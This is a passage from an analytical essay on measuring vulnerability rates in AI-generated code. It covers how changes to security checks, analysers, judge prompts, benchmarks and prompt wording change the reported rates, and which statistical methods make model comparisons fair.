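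The security check changed between the two studies, so the lower vulnerability rate doesn't establish that Copilot became safer. Some of the original study's custom CodeQL queries no longer worked, so Majdinasab and colleagues used other queries for four tasks. In three tasks about storing passwords, they did not count a weak hashing algorithm as a flaw, though the original study had. The number of vulnerable programs in those three tasks fell from 40 out of 61 to 3 out of 46. Majdinasab and colleagues also removed duplicates more strictly than the original study did.

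Without those seven tasks, whether the rate fell depends on how one averages. Counting every program equally, the rate over the remaining 22 tasks was 34.0% in 2021 and 34.9% in 2023, but it fell from 36% to 27% if every task counts equally. The two averages differ because the newer study had between 1 and 32 distinct programs per task, and several of the tasks with many programs had high rates. The margin of error on the 9-point fall is about 14 points, so we can't tell from these tasks whether Copilot improved.

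Some real improvement is plausible. GitHub announced in February 2023 that Copilot now filtered out common insecure patterns, including hard-coded passwords and unsafe file paths, and four of the seven excluded tasks concern those flaws. Results for individual tasks changed substantially in both directions. The vulnerable share fell from 8 of 12 to 0 of 16 in one SQL task and rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27 in another.

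Pearce and colleagues archived every program that Copilot wrote for their 2021 study, so a researcher could easily run the 2023 queries and the looser password rule on those programs. Any difference from the published 2021 rate would come only from the change in checking. The rest of the fall in the rate would be due to changes in Copilot, the removal of duplicates or chance.

### The same programs under different checks

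In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) used several checks to compare the security of C++ code written by three open models and by people. They checked 8,918 programs for 851 programming-competition problems. Whether the models' code appeared less secure than the human code depended on the check.

| Check | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Odds for AI relative to human code |
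|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
| Cppcheck | 38% | 45% | 0.68 |
| ESBMC | 57% | 60% | 0.75 |

Sanitizers report memory and arithmetic errors while a program runs on test inputs. Cppcheck is a static analyser. ESBMC is a model checker that searches all possible inputs, up to a limit, for one that causes an error. The odds in the last column account for similarities between programs for the same problem. The sanitizer odds also account for how many tests a program passed, and the Cppcheck odds also account for the program's length.

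The checks flag different programs partly because they detect different things. ESBMC flagged one program because it subtracts 1 from the number of items, which would overflow if that number were the lowest integer the computer can store. No test supplied such an input, so the sanitizers did not flag the program. Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were in both groups.

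Coverage depended on a superficial feature of the code. ESBMC initially failed to read 90% of the human programs, compared with 23% of those by Gemma, one of the three models. The main cause was a one-line shortcut for loading standard libraries, which human competitors often use and Gemma never did. After Mahmud and colleagues replaced that line and made two other harmless edits, the unreadable share of human programs fell to 21.5%.

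Each model wrote three programs per problem, which gave three complete runs. A model's vulnerability rate also varied between runs, by at most 1.8 points with the sanitizers but by up to 7.6 points with ESBMC.

These results suggest caution about any vulnerability rate reported without a human comparison. *The Illusion of Safety* notes that earlier studies used ESBMC alone and found more than half of AI-generated C programs vulnerable. But ESBMC also flags 60% of the human-written programs here.

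When a model judges whether code is vulnerable, the wording of the judge's own prompt can also affect the result. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a judge to look for vulnerabilities in "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Repeating 200 judgements at temperature zero changed 11 verdicts, while changing the judge's instructions changed 18. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark of security and functionality, tried four versions of its judge's instructions on 153 human-labelled cases. The judge's F1 score, which combines how many flaws it catches with how often its warnings are right, stayed between 0.84 and 0.88. That is reassuring, but a study applies the same judge prompt to every program, so any bias the prompt has won't average out over tasks.

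### Rates from 2025 and 2026

Published vulnerability rates for recent models run from under 10% to nearly 90%. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) tested the same eight models on three benchmarks, which shows how much of this range can come from the benchmark. The table gives the average percentage of vulnerable programs.

| What counts as vulnerable | SecCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
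|---|---|---|---|
| Only the flaw that the task targets | 8.5 | 20.7 | 17.6 |
| Any flaw | 13.2 | 33.4 | 37.0 |

These models write vulnerable code 8.5% or 37% of the time, depending on the benchmark and the counting rule. The counting rule also determines which benchmark looks hardest.

*CIPHER* (2026), which covers only cryptography, reports vulnerability rates from 56.0% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B to 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates combine equal numbers of prompts with insecure, neutral and secure guidance. On the neutral prompts alone, the rate across all seven models was 74.2%. In contrast, *SPLASH* found that 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs were insecure. The two studies tested different Claude models, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap. There are many ways to make a security mistake in cryptography, and *SPLASH* counted only programs that worked.

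The same model can have very different vulnerability rates in different experiments. When the prompt contained nothing politically sensitive, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 19% in CrowdStrike's experiment and 85% in the first attempt to replicate it, which used different tasks.

Security rates reported for methods of making models safer have the same problem. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an 80% security rate for SVEN doesn't mean the same as 80% for PromSec, because the original papers used different tasks and static analysers.

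Newer versions of a model don't always produce different types of vulnerabilities. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) gave real users' prompts to different model versions and often found a similar mix. But a similar mix is little evidence that the versions produce vulnerabilities equally often.

### When is one model safer than another?

Comparing two models on the same tasks removes a lot of noise, because a hard task is usually hard for both. In the invented example, the gap between two models tested on different sets of 50 tasks has a standard error of 8.1 points. If both models answer the same 50 prompts, and wording affects each model independently, the standard error of the gap on those tasks is 4.1 points, so a gap under about 8 points could come from wording and random sampling. With five wordings of each task and five programs per wording, that figure falls to about 3.6 points. Claims about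 tasks outside the benchmark need a larger gap, since one model may be better at some kinds of task and worse at others.

By this standard, many published differences are too small to support a ranking. In *Broken by Default*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a vulnerability rate of 60% and Llama 3.3 70B had 68%, a difference of four programs out of 50. Sternfeld and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder had a higher secure-and-functional rate than CodeLlama in four languages but a lower one in Python (38.7% against 40.0%), where the difference was one program out of 75.

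The ranking of two models can also reverse when the prompts change. On Cicalese and colleagues' unedited Java requests, 7 of Athene-V2's 127 programs were vulnerable (5.5%), compared with 11 of Phi-4's 120 (9.2%). On the shortened requests, Athene-V2 had the higher rate, 9.7% compared with 8.4%. This is weak evidence that wording reversed the order, because the first difference could easily be due to chance and some of the deletions removed requirements.

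Larger gaps between models are less likely to be due to prompt wording. On CWEval, the share of programs that worked but were vulnerable was 15 points higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If results varied with wording as much as in the invented example, that variation would give the gap a standard error of about 2 points, so wording could hardly explain the difference.

No study seems to have measured this directly by testing several models on several wordings of each security task, repeating the original wording, and reporting each model's results separately. Wang and colleagues come closest, but their tables for the reworded prompts show averages across all ten models.

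McNemar's test is a good choice for a paired comparison when each model writes one program per task. It uses only the tasks on which one program passed and the other failed, and measures whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. *CodeAssay* (2026) used it to compare two prompts on 185 tasks. GPT-4o's programs were correct on 87.0% of the tasks with one prompt and 89.7% with the other, a net gain of five tasks. If the model had gained ten tasks and lost five, the *p*-value would be 0.30. None of the differences was significant after correction for seven such comparisons.

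### Is one fixed wording fair?

Giving every model the same prompts keeps wording from affecting their ranking if the wording makes a task harder or easier for all of them by about the same amount, since the effect then cancels out when their vulnerability rates are compared. Using the same prompts is also enough if the gap between models is much larger than any plausible wording effect, or if the claim is only about those prompts.

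Testing models on the same prompts doesn't make their vulnerability rates comparable if a wording suits one model and not another. The best evidence on this comes from outside security. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied formatting such as separators, spacing and capital letters in prompts for ordinary language tasks. How well a format worked for one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another. They concluded that comparing models on one arbitrary format is questionable.

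The single-character edits that changed verdicts in Sternfeld and colleagues' experiment probably behave the same way. If an edit matters because a model is close to a tie between two continuations, there is little reason to expect another model to be close to a tie at the same point. These effects would mostly average out over many tasks, so a fixed wording is a bigger problem for a benchmark of 50 tasks than for one of 1,000. A shared template is a problem for both, because it could favour one model on every task. As *Position* notes, benchmarks built from public sources may also overlap with a model's training data, so a good score on the fixed prompts could partly reflect memorisation.

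### Worst cases and spreads

An average can hide a model's failures on some wordings of a task. ReCode's worst-case score exposes these failures by counting a problem as solved only if the model solves every edited version. A security benchmark could use the same rule, counting a version as solved only if the program both works and passes the security check.

Sclar and colleagues report a spread instead of a single score. The spread is the difference between a model's best and worst results over a set of plausible formats. Testing every format fully would take a lot of computation, so their method, FormatSpread, tests a few examples with each format and then concentrates on the formats most likely to be the best or the worst. The largest spread with Llama 2 13B was 76 percentage points of accuracy, an extreme case on a task where the model learned from a few examples in the prompt.

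Both measures depend on extreme values, which random variation also produces. Suppose a model writes a vulnerable program 40% of the time for a task, whatever the wording, and a researcher generates ten programs for each of five wordings. On average, the worst wording will appear to have a rate of about 58% and the best about 23%. The researcher would report a spread of 35 points although wording had no effect. Averaging over many tasks before taking the difference helps, but in the 50-task example, random sampling alone would still put the highest and lowest of the five wordings' averages about 4.5 points apart. To show how much spread to expect from chance, researchers should also run one wording five times and report the spread across those runs alongside the spread across wordings.

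Tessa and colleagues argue in *Position* that security is a worst-case property, so good average results create a false sense of safety. This is clearly right when an attacker can choose the prompt. When edits are accidental, nobody is searching for the worst wording, so a programmer who types a request once faces something close to the average risk. The worst case matters again for a company whose thousands of programmers phrase the same request differently, because some of them will hit the bad wording. It makes sense to report both figures, along with the number of wordings tested, because the worst case can only get worse as that number grows.

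### Better practice and its costs

Testing several wordings mostly adds human work. Wang and colleagues needed 1,980 prompts for their 165 tasks, and experts had to check that every rewording kept the original meaning. Generating the programs takes less effort, but five wordings with five programs each produce 25 programs per task instead of five, which is too many for a researcher to read by hand. A researcher can reduce the work by rewording only a random sample of the tasks, estimating *w* from them, and using it to widen the margin of error for the whole benchmark.

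Margins of error that account for the grouping of programs by task take little work to calculate. Mahmud and colleagues used a regression that treats the programs for one task as a group. A simpler method is the bootstrap, in which researchers draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the programs for each task together, recalculate the rate, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. To compare two models, researchers can calculate the difference between their rates each time instead. Intervals that account for grouping are wider, and some published rankings would not hold up under them.

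Publishing every generated program takes little storage and lets others apply new checks to old code. Tessa and colleagues showed that static analysers can pass many programs that don't work, and anyone with the programs can look for this later. Researchers should also publish the exact model version, the temperature, the full system prompt and the version of the security check. Even then, a company may withdraw the model, which would stop others from repeating the test. *Broken by Default* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one version of its benchmark and Claude Haiku 4.5 in a later one, and warns that the rates in its tables are therefore not directly comparable.
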